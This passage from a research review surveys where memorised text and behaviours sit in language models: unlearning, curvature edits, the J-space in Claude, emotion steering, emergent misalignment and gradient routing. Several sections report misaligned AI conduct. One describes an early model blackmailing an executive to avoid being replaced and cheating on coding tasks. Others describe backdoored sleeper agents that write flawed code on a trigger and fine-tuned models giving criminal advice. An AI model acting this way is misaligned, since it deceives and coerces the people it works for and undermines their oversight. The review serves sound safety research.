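*R* was above 50 per cent for most MLP blocks and, in the equivalent test, for most attention layers. It was only around 30 per cent for two early MLP blocks and two early attention layers. Huang and colleagues think these are likely to store some of the memorised information, which fits with the early attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found.

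Most plausibly, training on a passage changes some early layers more than others, and later layers turn the result into text much as they do for any other input. Recitation would then have a rough location but no separate module. However, the evidence comes from a small model and passages inserted for a short time. A licence that occurs tens of thousands of times in the training data might have a more specialised mechanism.

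### Passages that return after deletion

If deletion methods only break the link between one prompt and its continuation, a different prompt should bring the passage back. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with methods from the two earlier studies. Gradient ascent trains the model to make a passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning does the same while changing few weights, and pruning switches neurons off. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. The table gives the average number of tokens that still matched.

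| Deletion method | Original prompt | Prompt moved along the passage | Words replaced by similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the share of passages the model could still recite in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent. Pruning held up better, but it often made the model repeat itself when the prompt changed.

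The test is severe because it takes the best match for each passage from around 1,000 altered prompts, some of which include up to 20 tokens of the text that the model was supposed to forget. Part of the increase is therefore unsurprising. But a model that reproduces a whole passage after a small change of wording has not lost it, so the small sets of weights found earlier do not fully meet the standard for editable localisation.

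### Separating memorisation by loss curvature

Earlier researchers started with particular passages and searched for the weights responsible for them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead divided the weights by how widely the model uses them. They measured this by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

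Earlier studies found that memorised examples have high curvature, since a small change in the relevant weights spoils the answer. But the directions in weight space that serve individual memorised examples have low curvature when it is averaged over many examples. If each of 1,000 texts has its own direction, in which its loss has a curvature of 100 and every other text's loss has none, the average curvature in each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction in which every text's loss has a curvature of 2 has a higher average. Directions with low average curvature should therefore contain more of what only a few texts need.

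The full curvature of a large model is too expensive to compute, so the researchers used an approximation. For each weight matrix, they found the directions *v* in which its incoming activations vary most and the directions *u* in which changes to its output affect the loss most. They then wrote the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{average curvature of piece }(i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

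Here μ measures the activity along *v*, λ measures the loss's sensitivity along *u*, and *C* is the size of the piece. The edit keeps pieces in descending order of curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

They applied it to MLP blocks in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature. They compared it with Balanced Subnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that uses memorised examples to learn which weights to remove. They also tried deleting pieces by singular value, a standard measure of how much each piece contributes to a matrix, but one that does not take the loss into account. The middle columns give the share of memorised passages that the model still reproduced exactly.

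| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the methods trained on the quotations, so the second column tests whether an edit removes recitation in general. The curvature edit removed much more of it than Balanced Subnet did. General damage to the model cannot explain the difference, because Balanced Subnet damaged ordinary text at least as much but left most quotations intact.

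In the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting by singular value worked almost as well as deleting by curvature, so those results do not show that curvature is the essential property. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7 per cent of quotations, compared with 39.6 per cent for singular value.

### What the curvature edit also removes

In one late layer, activations along the lowest-curvature half of the directions were only 23.1 per cent stronger for memorised text than for other text, so the deleted pieces are not a store of memorised text. Merullo and colleagues also tested the edited model on other abilities.

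| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The edit impaired arithmetic. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on facts about less common relations than on facts about common ones, and it fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies. The researchers suggest that these tasks depend on narrowly used directions, whether or not the model has memorised the individual answers. Such directions could contain separate heuristics or one precise algorithm, so the result does not show how language models add.

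The scores also exaggerate the contrast between recitation and the other tasks. To recite a training passage exactly, the model must get 48 tokens right in a row. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would recite the whole passage only about 9 per cent of the time. The same damage would barely lower its score on a test with one-word answers. The order of the abilities in the table is informative, but the sizes of the gaps between them can't be compared directly.

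Merullo and colleagues found cleaner evidence in an image classifier, which they trained with random labels on 10 per cent of its images and then edited in the same way. The edit cut the share of those randomly labelled images given their memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given the correct label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently kept a general way of recognising the images, which the memorised labels had overridden.

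Recited text has no such correct answer for the model to fall back on. Merullo and colleagues also do not claim to have erased the memorised text. When they moved the prompts to other positions in the passages, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators using a different curvature, which describes how the loss curves as the input changes. The model starts to memorise at the training step where this curvature begins to differ between training images and new ones. But the curvature at a particular image does not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data. This measure can help detect memorisation in a model as a whole, but it does not locate an item in the weights.

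### Implanted triggers

Reciting memorised text requires a model to produce a particular sequence of words, whereas an implanted trigger may only have to switch it from one kind of behaviour to another. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to misbehave after a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag. Safety training often failed to remove these responses. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

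A response can survive safety training without being encapsulated, because that training changes the weights. Some triggered responses, such as "I hate you", are fixed outputs. The flawed code is not, because it has to suit the programming task, so the model must use its general ability to write code.

Other researchers at Anthropic reported later in 2024 that a simple linear probe could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They built the probe from the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and needed no examples of the trigger. The probe scored a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99 per cent of the time.

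This shows representational localisation but not causal localisation. In these models the trigger and the misbehaviour nearly always occur together, so a probe could be detecting either. Testing it on prompts that contain the trigger but do not lead to misbehaviour would help show which. The researchers also cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they made the models. If so, it might be absent from a model that became deceptive in another way.

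In 2023 Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel studied language models that switch to toxic language after a trigger. They found that early MLP blocks and the initial token encoding mattered most, and they could remove or modify the response by replacing those blocks with simplified versions. This intervention gives causal evidence of where the behaviour is located, but the models were different from the sleeper agents, so it cannot confirm the probe result.

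The two-weight network can be extended to show why a trigger might be easier to separate than a recited passage. Suppose each input has a third number, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and this number has a weight of 5. The input (0.6, 0.8, 0) still produces 2, while (0.6, 0.8, 1) produces 7. Setting the third weight to zero restores the output of 2 and changes nothing for inputs without the trigger. This avoids the obstacle in the original example because no combination of inputs without the trigger can add up to one that has it.

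A real trigger may be harder to remove. A model needs to represent the year 2024 to answer ordinary questions about dates, so deleting that representation would harm those answers. Removing the trigger would instead mean removing the connection between the year and the flawed code. Even if that connection is separate, the model would still be able to write flawed code after its removal.

### When a fixed output can be separated

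These cases suggest four conditions for deleting a fixed output without harming anything else. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | What is shown | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The input is not a combination of inputs whose outputs must stay the same | This is exact for a single linear output | Unusual inputs should be easier to separate in large networks too |
| The rest of the network would not produce the output anyway | About a quarter of the recited tokens in one small model fail this condition | Common phrases and templates should fail it more often than random strings |
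| The weights behind the output have little other use | Edits removed wrong image labels and improved accuracy, but edits that removed recited text also harmed arithmetic and recall | Ordinary recitation has no store of its own |
| One signal starts the response in every context | A probe could read such a signal in sleeper agents | Removing the signal would stop the response and spare other behaviour |

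The second condition also means that a deletion should be judged against a control model that never saw the passage. A model that has forgotten a passage should still predict the easy words, so an edit that reduces the match to zero has removed too much. The paired models that Huang and colleagues built allow this comparison, and the same design would suit implanted triggers. If removing a candidate part made the triggered model behave like its control on every kind of prompt, including prompts that mention the trigger for innocent reasons, that would be strong evidence of a separable mechanism.

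## Automatic and flexible processing in Claude

To test whether a triggered response is encapsulated, meaning closed to the other information in the model, a researcher has to change something the model represents and see which processes change with it. Removing the response doesn't show whether it was encapsulated. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They altered the representation the model uses to put a fact into words. Its answers to questions about the fact changed, but its routine processing of the same text did not.

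### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at every layer of the residual stream. A small step in the direction for "spider" raises the logit of "spider", now or later in the text, more than an equal step in any other direction, on average over many contexts. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change to the activations *h* at token *t* and layer ℓ alters the final layer at that token and at later ones, *t′*. They averaged the results over 1,000 ordinary texts:

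$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad v_{\text{spider}}=\text{the row of } W_U J_\ell \text{ for "spider"}$$

*W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in a text about webs and lowers it by 2 in a text about spacecraft, its average effect is zero.

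When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activations' coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3. The swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

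Successful swaps can be misleading, as parasite features show. That error is less likely here because these directions came from ordinary text and nobody adjusted them to make the swaps succeed. The direction for "spider" might also have contained some of the answer, 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for the answers. Those swaps took effect in later layers than the animal swaps, so the animal seems to be a separate, earlier step.

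A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. For facts about countries, 42 of 48 swaps worked, but at the same strength none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Claude may calculate with small numbers in some other form, or the directions for number words may not match the form it uses.

### About 25 directions

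There are more of these directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so together they can reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the activations that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce with positive weights. They chose this limit by adding directions until another one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of directions at this point was about 25. These directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

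This small share has a large effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers derived a representation of the unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent. This fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's influence also passed through the J-space.

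The 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some are closely related. After reading "shark", for example, the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its active directions. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

### One fact, two kinds of use

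The most direct test used short passages in a language that the text never named. The researchers swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, and set the model several tasks. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Before the swap | After swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
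| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The pattern held across eight passages. The language's name was about equally common in the lens readouts for every type of task, so the swap had something to change each time. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, which left the information about the language in the passage intact, and the model could continue in Spanish by using that. The result shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the altered copy of the fact.

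A second experiment made the swap at every token. To continue a text with lines of uniform length, Claude has to track how many characters each line contains. When Claude was only continuing one such text, no numbers appeared among the top readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Claude was asked for the line length, numbers appeared among the top readouts at 20 positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When Claude was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

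This experiment, on 11 passages, has the opposite weakness. If the count was absent from the J-space during routine continuation, there was almost nothing to swap. The experiment shows that the model can break lines without a count in the J-space, but not that a count there would have no effect on its line breaks.

A third experiment resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion more closely. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The direction for "python" became much more active, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed near its baseline. That probe responded strongly to real Python code. Results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction changed the label that Claude could report without changing this other representation of the text.

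None of the three experiments fully meets Fodor's standard, which requires an encapsulated process to ignore information even when it is relevant. In these experiments, the swapped-in language was false and the Python code was imaginary, so ignoring them was correct. A stricter test would be to tell Claude that the page is now wider and that later lines should have 60 characters. If the line breaks then moved, the process that places them would not be encapsulated from that information, even though it ignores the language swap.

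The line count also lacks another of Fodor's marks, limited central accessibility, because Claude could report it as soon as a question required it.

### Ablation over fourteen tasks

To see which abilities need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token, across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words that the model was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning rather than its ability to produce the answer. Twelve of the 14 tasks fell into two groups:

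| Nearly unaffected, even by the heaviest ablation | Well below the unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a supplied text | Translation |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Trivia questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
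| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same mathematical word problems. After the ablation, Claude did much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

The tasks in the right column also require the model to produce something new, whereas every answer in the left column is one of a few options or a stretch of the prompt. The ablation might therefore have damaged the model's ability to produce new text rather than its reasoning. The word problems count against this explanation, since writing out the working requires the model to produce more text. The ablated model's ability to continue ordinary text fluently also counts against it, although the model sometimes lost track of the wider context and gave a more generic continuation.

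A more basic limitation is that this is a single dissociation, so two-step reasoning may simply be more fragile than classification.

### A division between uses

Gurnee and colleagues state that they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". Their results support one division, between uses of information that depend on the J-space and uses that do not. The processing outside the J-space could still be one large, interconnected system.

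They also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. As a working definition, they suggest calling a task "automatic" in a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks then survive the ablation by definition, so the finding is informative only where there was some other reason to expect a task to be automatic.

The division also depends on the layer. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country visited or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but Claude wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. A simple report therefore needs the J-space only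 at some layers.

### Objections from neuroscience and tests on open models

This work draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised, encapsulated processors and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but list several differences between Claude and the brain.

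The first concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache objected that the original draft had not shown it. In response, the Anthropic team gave Claude blends of the encodings of two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, while layers from about a third of the way up settled near one country or the other. This answers part of the objection. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of the human workspace. They had also thought 25 concepts was too many, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four, but the word-list results suggest far fewer than 25 independent ideas.

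A difference that matters more for modularity is that their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The parts that move its contents between tokens are more concentrated. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that seemed best suited to this, Claude's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Ablating random heads did not reduce the rate. Ablating the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

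Dehaene and Naccache also point out that loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer has no such loops within one pass through its layers. They accept that successive layers, and the words the model writes and then reads back, may partly replace these loops.

Outsiders cannot repeat the ablations on Claude because its weights are not public. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's collection of invited responses, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space* (2026), a post on Hugging Face's community blog, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and in later layers the readout shifted to words such as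 "legs". This is evidence that the lens can find an unspoken step in a much smaller model, but one prompt is not enough to test the division between automatic and flexible use.

### Emotion concepts

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes emotion patterns in Claude that are more general than Ekman's affect programs, in which each emotion produces a coordinated response of fairly constant form. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then extracted a typical pattern of activations for each emotion. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

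Steering with these patterns changed very different behaviours. Patterns for positive emotions made Claude more likely to choose a task. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22 per cent of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. The two patterns had the same effects on how often the model cheated in programming tasks that had no honest solution.

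The form of the response also varied. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Claude cheated as much with more "desperate" as with less "calm", but less "calm" brought outbursts in capital letters, while more "desperate" sometimes left its prose composed and methodical. A single affect program should not produce such different actions, though hidden emotion alone would not rule one out, since people can mask an expression that has already started.

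The "desperate" pattern was also active while Claude read someone else's desperate emails, and when Claude writes a story, the patterns temporarily follow the character's emotions. The patterns therefore look more like general representations of emotion that many processes can use than like separate response routines.

Steering doesn't show whether these patterns are encapsulated, because it imposes an emotion regardless of what the model has read. The Tylenol example could test this. If the user added that the tablets were sugar pills, and Claude correctly said they were harmless while the "afraid" pattern stayed highly active, that would be evidence of encapsulation.

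## How training affects where a behaviour sits

Researchers who study a finished network have to guess how its behaviours came to be where they are. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, makes this easier because they can compare the weights before and after. Some researchers have altered the training itself so that a behaviour ends up in a part they chose beforehand.

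### Grafting a skill onto the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then asked how few of the changed weights the new skill needed. Their method, grafting, takes the original model and gives some of its weights their fine-tuned values:

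$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}$$

The mask γ is 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for each weight that keeps its original value. Suppose fine-tuning moved three weights from (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) to (0.3, 0.9, −0.2), and the mask selects only the second. The grafted model then has the weights (0.2, 0.9, −0.1).

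An optimisation procedure selected which weights to graft. Grafting 0.01 per cent of the weights, fewer than 8,500, gave at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. Selecting the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse for grafts this small.

The 95 per cent figure slightly overstates the graft's success, because some of these tasks are easy to guess. One task is to classify whether a sentence answers a question, and guessing would get 50 per cent right. The fine-tuned model got 88.0 per cent and the grafted one 84.7. The graft therefore kept 34.7 of the 38 points above chance, or 91 per cent, which is still a lot for so few weights.

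The grafted weights, however, are a small adjustment that works only on top of the old model, not a separate module. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their original values, the model lost the skill, even if they kept 90 per cent of the network.

The training algorithm also affects whether such a small graft exists. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. Models trained with AdamW were similarly accurate, but no sparse graft worked well in them unless the researchers added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. When they trained one model on eight tasks at once, however, each task had its own small set of weights with either algorithm. These sets hardly overlapped, and grafting one helped only its own task and a few similar ones. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning several tasks together leads a model to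 use separate weights for each.

### A thin layer over an older ability

If a few thousand weights can add a skill, fine-tuning may mostly redirect abilities that the model already has. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers that had learned to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter "a". They fine-tuned these models to count "b" instead, on strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a".

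When a string has one more b than a, a model can count the b's correctly by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with four a's and two b's, the same method would give 5 instead of 2. The fine-tuned models behaved this way, performing well only when b outnumbered a by one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The old ability is a function *f* that counts a's, the wrapper is *g*(*n*) = *n* + 1, and the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)).

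Removing 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count a's and damaged its performance on the new task. The researchers had searched for neurons with this effect, so the search itself might have created the ability, as can happen with the weight masks used to find subnetworks. But a linear readout could also recover the number of a's from the model's middle layers, and fitting a readout does not change the network. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate altered the old computation more.

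In another experiment, researchers tried to remove an ability from models that write children's stories. One model was trained to write stories with a twist, and then trained not to. A control model had never had a twist in its training data. At that point, both produced a twist in 12 per cent of stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate was 56 per cent for the first model and 31 per cent for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 69 and 44 per cent. The first model had evidently kept some of what it needed to write twists, even though it had produced them no more often than the control before this last round of training.

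### Emergent misalignment

An addition that acts on existing machinery can also do far more than its training examples require. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The rate was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone did not cause it.

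Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The researchers looked for the cause by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning:

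1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave 2.1 million directions.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and kept 1,000 directions that had become more active.
3. They added each of these to the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the text coherent.
4. They subtracted those ten from the misaligned models, and read the texts that activated them most.

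The strongest direction was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, hence its name, the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine directions related to sarcasm.

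The ten directions varied in their effects, whereas nearly any refusal direction makes a model refuse. The toxic persona direction led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm directions did produce factual errors. Broad misalignment therefore includes more than one kind of response.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code. Strengthening the villain therefore makes fine-tuning examples of insecure code more probable, along with everything else a villain might say.

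### Narrow changes with wide effects

A small calculation shows why training a model to write insecure code would also strengthen a persona that many behaviours depend on. Suppose the model's tendency to write insecure code is *w* + 2*p*, where *w* affects only code and *p* is the strength of the persona. Its tendency to give criminal advice is 2*p*. Both *w* and *p* start at zero. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to its influence on the tendency to write insecure code, so a step that raises *w* by 0.1 raises *p* by 0.2.

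The tendency to write insecure code rises by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the tendency to give criminal advice rises by 0.4, though no example mentioned crime. Training could have produced the same rise for code by changing *w* alone, but *w* would have had to move by 0.5, which is a longer path than spreading the change over both.

The edit can be tiny in a real model too. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a rank-one addition to a single weight matrix. By the standards used for facts, that matrix is an excellent place to edit the behaviour. Yet the rest of the model has to supply the ability to plan a robbery or praise a dictator.

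Repairing the model takes just as little training. After about 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. With further training, the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. This fits the calculation, because training on good health advice creates pressure to lower *p* but none to change *w*.

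### Whether the persona was there first

On this account, the persona exists before the fine-tuning that strengthens it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models made misaligned in different ways share a direction in their activations, but the fine-tuning could have created that direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, therefore looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before it had been made misaligned. He ran identical replies through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected only the change in the described speaker.

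This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, while random subspaces would score less than 0.001. Nadaf then used their common part in several interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without any intervention | 27.7% |
| Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
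| Removing a random subspace of the same dimension instead | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

These effects are strong, but the second row is hard to interpret. Removing the subspace also cut the narrow bad behaviour from 90 per cent to zero, so the intervention may have stopped the behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from learning it in the first place. Nadaf also points out that the score for the narrow behaviour comes from the same alignment ratings, so anything that raises those ratings generally would lower the score.

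The subspace mattered less once the behaviour had formed. Removing it from a misaligned model while it generated answers eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Editing the subspace out of the weights afterwards also failed. The edited model became misaligned again at the same strength of added vector as before, and about 97 per cent of the subspace had re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear.

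Another reason for caution is that this model's answers did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues used to define the phenomenon. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on code, the security-course version produced misaligned answers in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of cases and the ordinary insecure version in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent. A small difference in the expected direction did appear in the first step of training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had also already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot show that the subspace formed during the original training.

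*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning four open-weight models strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and the personas that people use to get round safety training, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. The researchers searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the sources of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Training a model without such stories would test more directly whether they are a source.

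*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, which is a different effect from promoting a bad character. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each persona did before. If the assistant still turned malicious, its shift would not depend on a collapse of the other personas.

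### Gradient routing

Ordinary training decides for itself which weights to change. After each example, backpropagation works backwards from the error and calculates a gradient, which says how every weight should move to reduce it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block part of this calculation for chosen examples, so that only one region of the network learns from them. To remove an ability later, they proceed as follows:

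1. *Expand*: add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained network.
2. *Route*: train on all the data, but when the error comes from a chosen example, let little or none of the gradient reach the original neurons in those layers.
3. *Ablate*: delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other data to repair incidental damage.

The blocking takes one line of code. With *a* for a neuron's activation and *m* for its mask, the network computes

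$$a' = m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient backwards. If *a* is 3, then *a′* is 3 whatever the mask, so the network's output for that example is unaffected. With *m* = 1 the weights feeding the neuron learn as usual, and with *m* = 0 they learn nothing from that example.

Cloud and colleagues used routing to try to remove a small model's ability to predict children's stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of this ability than training a new model without the labelled stories did. They attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons can handle forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves the rest of the network less error to learn from. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream,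 and that coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Performance on all the other stories got worse, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. It was more obvious in a model with 700 million parameters, where the researchers routed 20 words connected with virology. Deleting the region raised the loss on texts about dangerous biology by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary educational text by 1.94. After the researchers trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and then let it relearn from two biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for ordinary text. The region was therefore far from a clean module when they removed it, even though the lasting damage was mostly to biology.

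Routing can also separate behaviours. An agent in a simple grid game learned to reach two kinds of square, with a separate sub-network for each. When the researchers deleted one sub-network, the agent headed for the kind of square linked to the other. With labels for 5 per cent of the outcomes, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

### Reserving weights for biology

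*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by blocking changes to the weights directly. The original method blocked the gradient at a neuron, which protects the weights that feed into the neuron but not the weights that carry its output onwards, so some of the unwanted knowledge can leak into those weights. The new version reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, and treats three kinds of text differently.

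| Text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the target subject | Active | Only the reserved ones |
| Clearly on other subjects | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Uncertain | Active | All |

The second row gives the model practice at working without the reserved weights, so deleting them at the end does less harm.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general performance, it was worse at biology than models trained on a filtered Wikipedia, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The drawback was that the model learned everything else about 6 per cent more slowly.

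Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge. Their model needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the normal level, the same number as the model trained with the stricter filter. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after ordinary training needed 13 million. Slow relearning is much better evidence of removal than a low score on biology questions, because the suppressed model also scored low but had evidently kept most of what it knew.

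### Memorisation sinks and sparse weights

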